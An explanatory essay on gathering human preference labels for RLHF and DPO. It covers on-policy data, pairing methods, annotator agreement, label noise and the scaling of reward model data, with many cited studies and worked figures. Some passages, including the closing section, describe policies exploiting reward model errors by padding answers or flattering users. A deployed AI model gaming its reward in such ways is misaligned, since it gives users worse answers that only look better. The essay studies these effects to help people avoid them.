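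The 17 models were popular in August 2024, so hardly any model being trained today will have responses in the dataset. But reward models trained on it scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model judges responses, each about ten points above the best earlier reward models. A reward model can therefore learn a lot about general response quality from comparisons between other developers' models, but it is less certain that these comparisons are enough to train a particular policy.

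### Why old comparisons lose value

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators judged. Suppose the policy has learned to recommend freezing only the yolks, and it now starts adding storage times, some of them wrong. None of the old pairs involved storage times, so the reward model's scores for them are guesses. Annotators would catch the errors in new comparisons between the current policy's answers.

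The problem is different with DPO, because training directly changes the probabilities of the responses in the preference dataset. If the current model would almost never write those responses, much of the change affects text that users will rarely see.

Meta kept collecting new comparisons as its models changed. Llama 2's annotators worked in 14 weekly batches while the team trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Llama 3 went through six rounds, each with new annotations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the reward model trained on comparisons from every round so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. For images, the team dropped batches that had become too far off-policy, for instance after a change of base model. A reward model can still learn what annotators value from an old pair, but a policy trained directly on that pair may only learn to avoid a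 mistake it no longer makes.

Using only the newest responses also carries a risk. Llama 2's third RLHF version trained only on answers from the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions. Those answers were examples to imitate, not comparisons, but a policy trained on a narrow set of recent comparisons could plausibly lose skills in the same way.

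Repeated collection also puts pressure on the training team. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the aim of visibly improving the model by week four or five. If the team can't use one batch to train a better model before the next is due, it ends up paying for comparisons between responses from models it doesn't trust.

### How strong is the evidence for on-policy data?

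The need for on-policy data is widely accepted but, as Lambert admits, "not well documented". His textbook cites *RewardBench 2*, in which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with PPO using 17 different reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is an open model that had already learned from demonstrations, and it averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. DPO on the preference data used for the reward models gave a score of 60.3. Decent reward models built from the same model family as the policy all brought it to about that level, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results fell sharply when the reward model started from a different model, Llama Instruct, or had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy.

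This is weaker support for on-policy comparisons than it first appears. Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's starting point and its training prompts, rather than holding these fixed and changing which model wrote the responses. They also found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the reward model picked the best of 16 finished responses from the same starting policy. So the mismatch causes harm mainly during policy training. This may be because the policy moves into text that the reward model misjudges, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

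*CroCo* (2026) reports a more direct test. Its pipeline trains a model with DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, which improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. When the team used responses from aya-3B instead and changed nothing else, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. Poor data probably doesn't explain this, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. However, aya-3B's smaller size may still make its responses less useful for training EuroLLM-9B than EuroLLM-9B's own.

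*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training on a model's own responses did not always help, and that responses from a more distant source sometimes improved the model more. The effect depended on the stage of training and on how diverse and good the responses were. If a model answers a prompt badly every time, its own responses include no good answer to learn from, so early in training it may need answers from another source.

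Many developers can use a compromise even if they can't keep annotators available throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of responses from the current model before DPO starts or resumes, having them labelled, and mixing them with older data. The new responses are less fresh than ones collected throughout training, but annotators can work at their own pace.

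### Better models make harder pairs

Fresh comparisons also have a drawback, because near-ties become more common as the model improves. This happened with Llama 2 while its weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. The batches grew partly because Meta recruited more annotators and partly because the annotators became faster. The last three batches made up 45 per cent of the total, so Meta collected nearly half of its labels when the comparisons were hardest to judge. The average example also grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, mostly because the team deliberately collected longer conversations.

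When two strong models give similar responses, harder prompts can bring out differences between them, though the responses usually take longer to judge. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Reward models scored answers to the later prompts lower, which suggests that the prompts had become harder. Llama 3's team also made its prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at areas where the model lagged.

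### A close pair and a lopsided pair

Whether near-ties waste annotators' time depends on what makes the two responses close. Suppose a developer wants to know whether annotators like a caveat in an answer. The caveat either adds 0.5 to the answer's score or subtracts 0.5, and the developer initially considers both equally likely.

In the close pair, the answers are identical except for the caveat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the answer with the caveat 62 per cent of the time if they like caveats and 38 per cent if they don't. One vote for that answer moves the odds that they like caveats from even to about 1.65 to 1. Each label is noisy, since 38 per cent of votes point the wrong way, but about 25 are typically enough to reach odds of 20 to 1.

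In the lopsided pair, the answer with the caveat is also 4 points better for other reasons, perhaps because the alternative is garbled. The gap is 4.5 or 3.5 points, and annotators choose the better answer 98.9 or 97.1 per cent of the time. Nearly every label is correct, but a vote for the better answer only moves the odds to 1.02 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes roughly 300 to 400 labels.

If annotators are hurried and their reliability β is 0.5, every gap is halved. The close pair then needs about 100 labels and the lopsided pair a little over 200, so the close pair's advantage shrinks from more than tenfold to about twofold. Close pairs are therefore a better use of careful annotators than of hurried ones.

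Even careful annotators provide little information when they compare two responses that are close only because one paraphrases the other. Llama 2's near-ties probably included some of these pairs as well as pairs of different responses that were similarly good, and the strength label doesn't show which is which. For Llama 3, Meta left pairs with similar responses out of training.

### Pairing by tournament

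Most developers pair responses more or less at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tried methods from chess and voting theory instead. In a Swiss tournament, each round matches players with similar running scores, so strong players soon stop meeting weak ones. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, chooses the pairs with the largest value of

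p × (1 − p),

where p is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. This is the same quantity as σ(gap) × (1 − σ(gap)), and it is largest when the result is a toss-up.

The test was a simulation with no people or language models. A formula decided each comparison between pairs of 100 items with hidden values, and items of equal value tied a third of the time. The simulation scored each method by how well its estimates correlated with the hidden values. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Two other methods eventually did better, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 comparisons to do so, and comparing every item with every other and counting wins took more than 15,000.

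Developers could probably expect far less than a sevenfold saving in RLHF. With 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item takes part in about 50. In most preference datasets, a response appears in only one or a few comparisons, and the reward model has to judge responses that no annotator has seen, which is harder than ranking a fixed set of items. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge this difference and present their methods as a way to assemble better pairs for a reward model, not as a replacement for one.

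The method also works in rounds, because choosing the pairs for each round requires the results of the previous one. That would be awkward for a developer who wants to send out all the pairs at once, but it works well with weekly batches, since the reward model trained on one week's labels can help choose the next week's pairs.

### The best of N

Another approach is to generate N responses to a prompt, find the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. N = 2 is the ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest version, where the rejected response is a separate random draw, the learned score gap between two responses is approximately

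(N − 1) × log(F₁ / F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of the model's responses that score no higher than each of the two. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the gap is 0.59 when N = 2 and 8.8 when N = 16. A wider gap makes it less likely that errors from limited data will put the two in the wrong order.

A large N leaves the reward model with few comparisons between middling responses to train on, although it may have to rank many such responses later. The chosen response is nearly always excellent, and if the rejected one is the worst of the set, it is nearly always poor. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main expense.

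Their experiments broadly support this, though the labels came from a formula or a reward model instead of people. On synthetic data, N = 2 matched or beat larger values with at least 8,192 pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 per cent. The more realistic test used UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. In that test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger N needed a quarter of the pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384).

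For human annotators, though, the advice could easily backfire. According to the paper, finding the best of N responses takes about log₂N comparisons, or four when N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Every response except the winner has to lose once, so it takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15. Finding 2,048 winners would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. An annotator who instead read all 16 responses and picked one would still have twice as much to read in total as with the ordinary pairs. It would also be odd to collect 15 judgments and train on one pair. A large N makes sense for people when they can scan the candidates quickly, as with images, or when software shortlists them.

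The same paper has more useful advice on which models to sample from. The gap that a reward model learns between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality, so the pool should contain plenty of responses in the region that matters. The team tested this by adding or removing responses in different quality bands, with N = 4:

- For safety, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.
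- For school mathematics, adding more top-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, because the generating model was already strong and the reward model needed to tell correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.
- For general prompts, accuracy fell when the team concentrated responses in the middle and upper range.

A developer who always samples from the strongest available model may therefore make the reward model worse at detecting bad answers. Developers can easily fix this by including responses from an older or weaker variant.

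These results concern the accuracy of reward models, and the effect on a policy may differ. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) generated six responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. In several cases, DPO did better on two responses picked at random from the six than on the best and the worst, so a wider gap in reward evidently doesn't always produce a better policy.

### Letting the model choose what to label

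Active selection means using the current model to decide which labels to collect next. Liu and colleagues describe it as experimental design, in which each new comparison should reduce the reward model's uncertainty as much as possible. Some methods also choose the annotator, so that a question about tax law goes to someone likely to know the answer. This could save careful annotators for the pairs that need them. If a method chooses only the pairs, the hardest ones may go to whoever is free.

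Methods differ in which pairs they select for labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties. It proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) continually updates its estimate of each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to pick pairs. It reports strong results from fewer annotations across several kinds of prompt and training method.

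In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of selecting pairs with a large score gap, because training on such a pair changes little if the policy already favours the better response. Their system, DOTA, selects the pairs that would change the policy most. It estimates the size of the training update from how likely the current policy is to write each of the two responses, which takes a single pass through the model. It also picks out promising prompts before generating responses to all of them. On three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut computation by a factor of three with no loss of performance across 13 tasks.

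The threefold saving is in computation. Because a reward model supplied the labels, the experiment did not measure annotator hours. A pair produces a large update when its label contradicts the policy, which can happen because an annotator made a mistake. With human labels, selecting for large updates could therefore select mislabeled pairs disproportionately, a problem that a consistent automatic judge would largely hide.

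Random choice also performs closer to active selection than the theory implies. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares the two in online DPO, where the policy generates new pairs throughout training, using several models, datasets and AI judges. Active selection had little advantage over random choice. This may be because fresh responses from the current policy are already relevant and often close in quality, which leaves less room for selection to help. A developer with a fixed annotation budget would probably do better to have annotators compare fresh responses quickly, and to try active selection on a small batch before relying on it.

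## How much harm do wrong labels do?

Comparing new responses quickly is a good use of a budget only if the mistakes caused by rushing do little harm. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, which is hard to measure, and on whether the mistakes cancel out.

### How often do annotators agree?

Researchers usually judge label quality by agreement, the share of pairs to which two annotators give the same label. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses for InstructGPT, one of the first general-purpose language models trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Screening evidently did not raise agreement, though it may have improved the labels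 in other ways.

Recent agreement rates are no higher. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (a kappa of 0.503) than on the arts (0.348). In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labelled 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data, two to a pair. The two students gave the same verdict on 59 per cent of pairs, or 81 per cent if "no preference" counts as compatible with any verdict. Published agreement rates are therefore hard to compare unless ties are counted the same way.

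People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that some disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same tastes.

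### Why agreement is not accuracy

The flip rate, ε, is the share of labels that name the wrong response as better, measured against a reference judgement such as an expert's. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Agreement of 73 per cent corresponds to a flip rate of about 16 per cent, not 27, because only one of the two annotators is wrong when they disagree. The paper on research reports describes its 71.4 per cent agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. But by the same formula, a model that always picked the better response would match a single expert about 83 per cent of the time.

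The formula fails when annotators make the same mistake, because they agree but are wrong. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. Each group agreed internally on the same 2,885 pairs, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of them. If such a pair has a right answer, one group was unanimously wrong.

Experts don't provide a firm reference either. Over the whole dataset, the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. This makes published flip rates hard to interpret. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites rates of 19 to 37 per cent for crowd workers' labels on one set of chat comparisons, but how many of those labels are actually wrong depends on how reliable the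 reference is.

Agreement can also be low when nobody has made a mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the scores of two responses differ by 1.65, each annotator picks the better one 84 per cent of the time, and two annotators agree 73 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's agreement figure could therefore come from annotators flipping 16 per cent of labels on obvious pairs, or from annotators making no careless errors on moderately close ones.

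### Carelessness, vague prompts and taste

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs on which everyone had a slight preference or none. By that definition, annotators were divided on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then assigned causes to samples of the divided pairs. The table shows the most common causes as percentages of the divided pairs, and a pair can have more than one cause.

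| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Underspecified prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

Careless reading is most likely to matter in the last row, where an annotator may have missed a false claim, though two people can also notice the same error and weigh it differently. One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and one response described the server while the other started acting as one. Reading more carefully wouldn't tell an annotator which the user wanted, so the remedy is a clearer prompt. Another prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators may disagree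 about this pair because they want different things.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that style or a vague prompt influences more than 75 per cent of disagreements. This figure may overstate the role of taste, because the researchers inferred the causes from the pairs themselves, and a careless click on the shorter response looks the same as a real preference for brevity. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

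Dsouza and Kovatchev provide some contrary evidence. Their students judged the same responses twice, once in pairs and once by rating each response separately. The items that caused strong disagreement in one format overlapped by only about 25 per cent with those in the other. If stable differences in taste had caused the disagreement, the students should have disagreed over many of the same items both times. The two measures of disagreement are not identical, so this is only a hint that passing noise matters more than the table suggests.

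A reward model should ideally give two responses similar scores if people's tastes are divided between them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models instead favoured one response about as decisively as they did on pairs with high agreement, whether they were trained on the majority verdict or on every individual label. A policy trained on those scores will tend to serve one taste and ignore the other.

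### What random errors cost

Suppose a fraction p of careful annotators would choose response B, and each label then flips with probability ε. The recorded label favours B with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If 90 per cent of careful annotators would pick the answer that warns about frozen egg whites, and a fifth of labels are flipped at random, that answer wins 74 per cent of the time. Its lead over an even split falls from 40 points to 24. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO's best-fitting policy learns exactly this reduced probability. The better answer stays ahead at any flip rate below one half, so enough data still ranks the two answers correctly.

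Flips therefore have to be paid for in extra labels. Among n labels on a close pair, B's share of the vote varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), whether or not some labels have flipped. But the lead that has to stand out from this variation is smaller by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Making up for that takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, so n labels carry about as much information as

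n(1 − 2ε)²

clean ones.

| Flip rate ε | Remaining signal, 1 − 2ε | Value of one label, (1 − 2ε)² | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1,563 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2,778 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 6,250 |

Reducing the flip rate from 30 to 20 per cent more than doubles the value of each label, while reducing it from 10 per cent to zero adds 56 per cent. The earlier hypothetical budget of 1,000 hours covers 30,000 quick comparisons or 7,500 careful ones. If quick annotators flip 30 per cent of labels and careful ones flip 10 per cent, both sets are worth 4,800 clean labels. If the quick annotators flip only 20 per cent, their set is worth 10,800 clean labels, more than twice as much as the careful set.

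When the agreement formula holds, (1 − 2ε)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one. A developer who measures 73 per cent agreement can then count each label as about 0.46 of a clean one without knowing which labels are wrong.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a result of the same form for trained policies. They modify the DPO loss so that, on average, the flips do not bias it. For a policy with d parameters, the error is then at most of the order of

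(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n),

which stays the same as long as n(1 − 2ε)² does. The proof assumes that flips are random and equally likely on every pair, that the developer knows the flip rate, and that the policy has a simple form, comparable to training only a language model's last layer. Real annotation is unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly, so the table is better for comparing two annotation plans than for predicting a model's quality.

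The rule also depends on the two responses being close in quality. If 95 per cent of careful annotators would choose the same response, a flip rate of 10 per cent leaves a label with only about 25 per cent of its information, not the 64 per cent given by the rule. The loss is larger because votes for the worse response are rare and informative when labels are clean, but at this flip rate most of them are errors.

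Annotators seldom make mistakes at the same rate on every pair. An annotator with low reliability β errs mostly on close pairs, where halving β loses as much information as flipping a quarter of the labels at random. Such an annotator still does reasonably well on obvious pairs, whereas random flips affect obvious and difficult pairs equally often.

### Errors that point the same way

If annotators share a bias towards length, a reward model trained on more of their labels learns that bias more precisely. Suppose response A is 0.5 points better than B, but B is longer, and annotators give it 0.8 points of credit for that. They then prefer B by 0.3 points and choose it 57 per cent of the time. With 25 labels, the majority still favours A about 23 per cent of the time. With 101 labels it does so about 7 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 almost never.

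An ordinary-looking flip rate can hide such a bias. If one pair in ten is like this and annotators flip 10 per cent of the others at random, the overall flip rate is about 15 per cent. Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, each label would be worth half a clean one. But the reward model also learns to reward length, which policy training can easily exploit because padding an answer takes much less skill than improving it. The same would happen with flattery if annotators tended to prefer responses that praise the user's ideas.

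Whether a shared taste counts as an error depends on what the developer wants. People often disagree about length, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotations still lean towards long responses overall. Some people's taste for brevity cancels out part of others' taste for detail, and the remaining lean becomes clearer as the dataset grows.

Software can find some annotators' habits by comparing their labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preferences and each annotator's reliability together, using a table for each annotator that separates correct labels from systematic errors. This could expose one person who always prefers longer responses, but probably not a habit that everyone shares, because the estimated preferences come from the same labels. To deal with a shared habit, the developer needs a judgement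 from outside the group, and perhaps better annotator training.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by deliberately corrupting some of them. Nearly all such experiments use errors that don't consistently favor one kind of response, so they provide little evidence about the harm done when annotators prefer longer or more flattering responses.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their peak accuracy. The researchers call the datasets extremely noise invariant, but measuring accuracy as a share of the peak makes the loss look small. If a model's peak accuracy is 70 per cent, guessing, which is right half the time, already achieves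 71 per cent of that peak. Keeping 79 per cent of it would mean an accuracy of 55 per cent, about five percentage points better than guessing.

They also found that flips moved the predicted probabilities towards one half without reversing most rankings, as the formula implies. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, a preference probability that should be 90 per cent becomes 66 per cent, and the learned score gap falls from about 2.2 to 0.66. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, because it depends only on which response scored higher. Predictions moved towards one half faster on the Anthropic and Arena data than on the other two datasets, which may mean that the Anthropic and Arena labels contained more errors to begin with. In all these experiments, the flips were added to any errors already in the labels.

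Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied both the quality and the number of labels. They used gold reward models in place of annotators and controlled the error rate with a parameter, β. They tested error rates from 5 to 38 per cent with 40,000 labels and, separately, 5,000 to 40,000 labels at a fixed β. They judged each reward model trained on these labels by the quality of the response it picked from 500.

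Performance fell as labelling errors increased, but how much depended on the training objective. When fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong, the Bradley–Terry model did better than a simple classifier, which learns to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected from that response alone. With more errors, the Bradley–Terry model's performance fell further than the classifier's. The classifier also improved more consistently as labels were added. A developer with a large, hastily labelled dataset might therefore recover some quality by changing the objective, without using more annotator time.

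Sun and colleagues also show that an annotator's flip rate depends partly on the responses being compared, because accuracy depends on β multiplied by the spread of the responses' scores. In one example, annotators label 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly, and a tenfold increase in the square of that product raises this to 84.3 per cent. Pairing more varied responses would therefore lower the flip rate as effectively as hiring better annotators. The labels might not be more useful, though, because a pair carries less information when one response is clearly better.

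To measure the effect on the policy, Gao and colleagues used DPO to train a small language model to summarise posts and hold conversations, then had a gold reward model compare its responses with those of the starting model. Below a flip rate of 30 per cent, each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the (1 − 2ε)² rule if the dataset is large, because the 16 per cent of the information that remains at a 30 per cent flip rate may be enough to learn most rankings, whereas at 40 per cent only 4 per cent remains. Training still helped at 45 per cent, but completely random labels made the policy worse than the starting model.

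These three experiments used small or old models. Afsharrad and colleagues provide a more recent test in their work on graded preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 after replacing some of the labels with random ones, and measured RewardBench accuracy, in per cent:

| Labels replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
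| 25% | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 53.2 |

A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels with random ones weakens the signal as much as flipping 25 per cent of them. By the rule, the 8,677 training pairs are then worth about 2,200. The reward model's average accuracy falls to 75.7 per cent, and its error rate rises by more than half, from 15.7 to 24.3 per cent.

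In the same experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label up or down one level at random. It can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, and it doesn't favour long responses or any other kind. Applying it to every label hardly affected the average. This is reassuring about annotators who use the scale inconsistently, but it doesn't test the effect of a bias that annotators share.

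### Why hard cases suffer first

In the table above, replacing half the labels with random ones lowers the score by 1.9 points on Safety and 9.2 on Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The Reasoning score falls more, by 18.5 points, but that result is less reliable because a reward model trained entirely on random labels scored higher there than one trained with half its labels randomized. The Chat Hard score falls with each increase in random labels, so it is better evidence that difficult comparisons need cleaner labels.

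Wrong labels can do most of their harm on close pairs, so a benchmark average can understate it. Suppose a reward model trained on clean labels estimates score gaps with a typical error of 0.5. If wrong labels reduce the information in the data to a quarter, the typical error doubles to 1. The model still picks the better response 99.9 per cent of the time for an easy pair with a true gap of 3, but its accuracy on a hard pair with a gap of 0.5 falls from 84 to 69 per cent. On a benchmark with four easy pairs for every hard one, average accuracy falls only from about 97 to 94 per cent.

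The damage doesn't show on some benchmarks. Shen and colleagues found that flipping preference labels hardly affected Chat and Safety scores until 40 per cent of the labels were flipped. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of their reward models were too weak for differences to show, because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Their finding of robustness therefore applies mainly to the easier categories.

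Averaging can also hide errors in the labels. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the experts' verdicts and again by the crowd workers', and the order was the same despite the reversals on individual pairs. The reversals largely cancelled out, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Jha estimates that with ten models in the same range, changing the annotators would alter the order 86 per cent of the time.

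Label errors do the most damage on pairs of responses that are close in quality, which become common as a policy improves. To find out whether faster annotation is acceptable, a developer should test the reward model on close pairs from the current policy, labeled by people who took their time.

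## How much does each additional comparison help?

Developers can make up for random errors with extra labels, but only while extra labels still improve the model. Published results seem to conflict on when that improvement stops. In some experiments, a few thousand comparisons are nearly enough, while in others accuracy is still rising after a million. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. With more comparisons, a reward model usually keeps getting slightly better at judging pairs like those it trained on, but it may not get better at judging other kinds. The policy also often stops improving before the reward model does.

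### What the early experiments found

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) gives an early estimate, based on reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. The models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, so the eightfold increase added a little over 3 per cent. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 per cent and required no extra annotator time.

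Meta's Llama 2 team retrained its reward models as weekly batches of comparisons arrived, and the models were still improving after more than a million comparisons. But later batches compared responses from newer versions of the chat model, and the test pairs came from every batch. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training on newer responses rather than on more comparisons.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues found that adding data helped much less. They trained reward models on increasing portions of four public datasets, which ranged from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by 2.4 to 4.7 per cent. Larger reward models gained less than small ones. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, models reached 95 per cent of their final accuracy with only 10 to 25 per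 cent of the examples, though, as with the label-flipping results, reporting accuracy as a share of the final figure makes the remaining gain look small.

On RewardBench, which covers many kinds of task, larger portions of a dataset often didn't help and sometimes lowered the score. Ten thousand examples from SafeRLHF, the strongest of the four on safety, beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI tested its reward models on the task they had trained for. A dataset can keep improving a model's judgement of summaries without improving its judgement of code.

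Later work also suggests that a dataset's content matters more than its size. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two well-regarded datasets and found that one helped more with factual accuracy and the other with safety and staying on topic. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, whichever model they started from. But combining datasets has limits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that almost all the popular public datasets combined gave worse results than its own curated mixture.

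### Fifteen million forum votes

Few developers could pay people for enough comparisons to test much larger datasets. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes from Stack Exchange instead. They paired two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as the chosen response. This gave them about 15 million pairs, roughly ten times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. They trained models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and measured the pairwise loss on comparisons from other sources.

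| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Effect of more forum pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a polished answer that is off-topic, incomplete or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Prefer the correct answer in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge or following instructions | None for the 1.5B model, mixed for the 7B model, consistent improvement for the 72B model |
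| Subjective | Predict the choices of Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement at any size, and sometimes a higher loss |

The adversarial improvement probably comes from unlearning a bias towards longer answers. Voters tend to favour longer answers, so a reward model can do fairly well early on by judging length. Very early in training, the models classified 82 per cent of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent when the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Most of the later progress came from the minority of pairs in which the shorter answer won. A developer who could find such pairs in advance might need far fewer comparisons.

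Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the same change explains the flat subjective results. As their models relied less on length and formatting, they agreed less with judges who like long, heavily formatted answers. Adjusting for style made a large difference on the Arena and GPT-4 tests but almost none on HelpSteer2, where the loss didn't improve either. Style therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the team leaves the question open. People on a technical forum may value different things from people judging a chatbot.

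The best dataset size also depended on the benchmark. The team had its reward models pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt. The 72B model's picks scored highest on Alpaca Eval, a benchmark with an AI judge that tends to reward length, after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions call for concise answers, their scores kept improving until 10 million pairs.

Forum votes may be most useful for training a reward model before it trains on paid comparisons. After training on the forum pairs and then on about 7,000 from HelpSteer2, a 7B reward model picked responses that scored 70.3 on Arena Hard. Training on HelpSteer2 alone gave 65.9, and training on 100,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback gave 67.9. The forum pairs added 4.4 points when followed by HelpSteer2, but only 2.2 when the second dataset had 800,000 comparisons. A large set of cheap comparisons can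 evidently replace some careful ones, but it helps less as a developer collects more careful ones.

### When optimisation goes too far

These results are mostly about how well a reward model judges responses, but developers want to know how much it can improve a policy. That depends on how hard they can optimise before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains in quality. Its score is partly real quality and partly error, so the highest-scoring response is probably overrated. If the error has the same variance as quality, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in score is real on average. If extra comparisons halve the variance of the error, two thirds of the gain is real.

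Errors of this kind shrink the gain but can't reverse it. Over-optimisation gets worse when the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that annotators saw, but the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range. In OpenAI's summarisation work, human judges preferred the summaries after light optimisation, but after heavy optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

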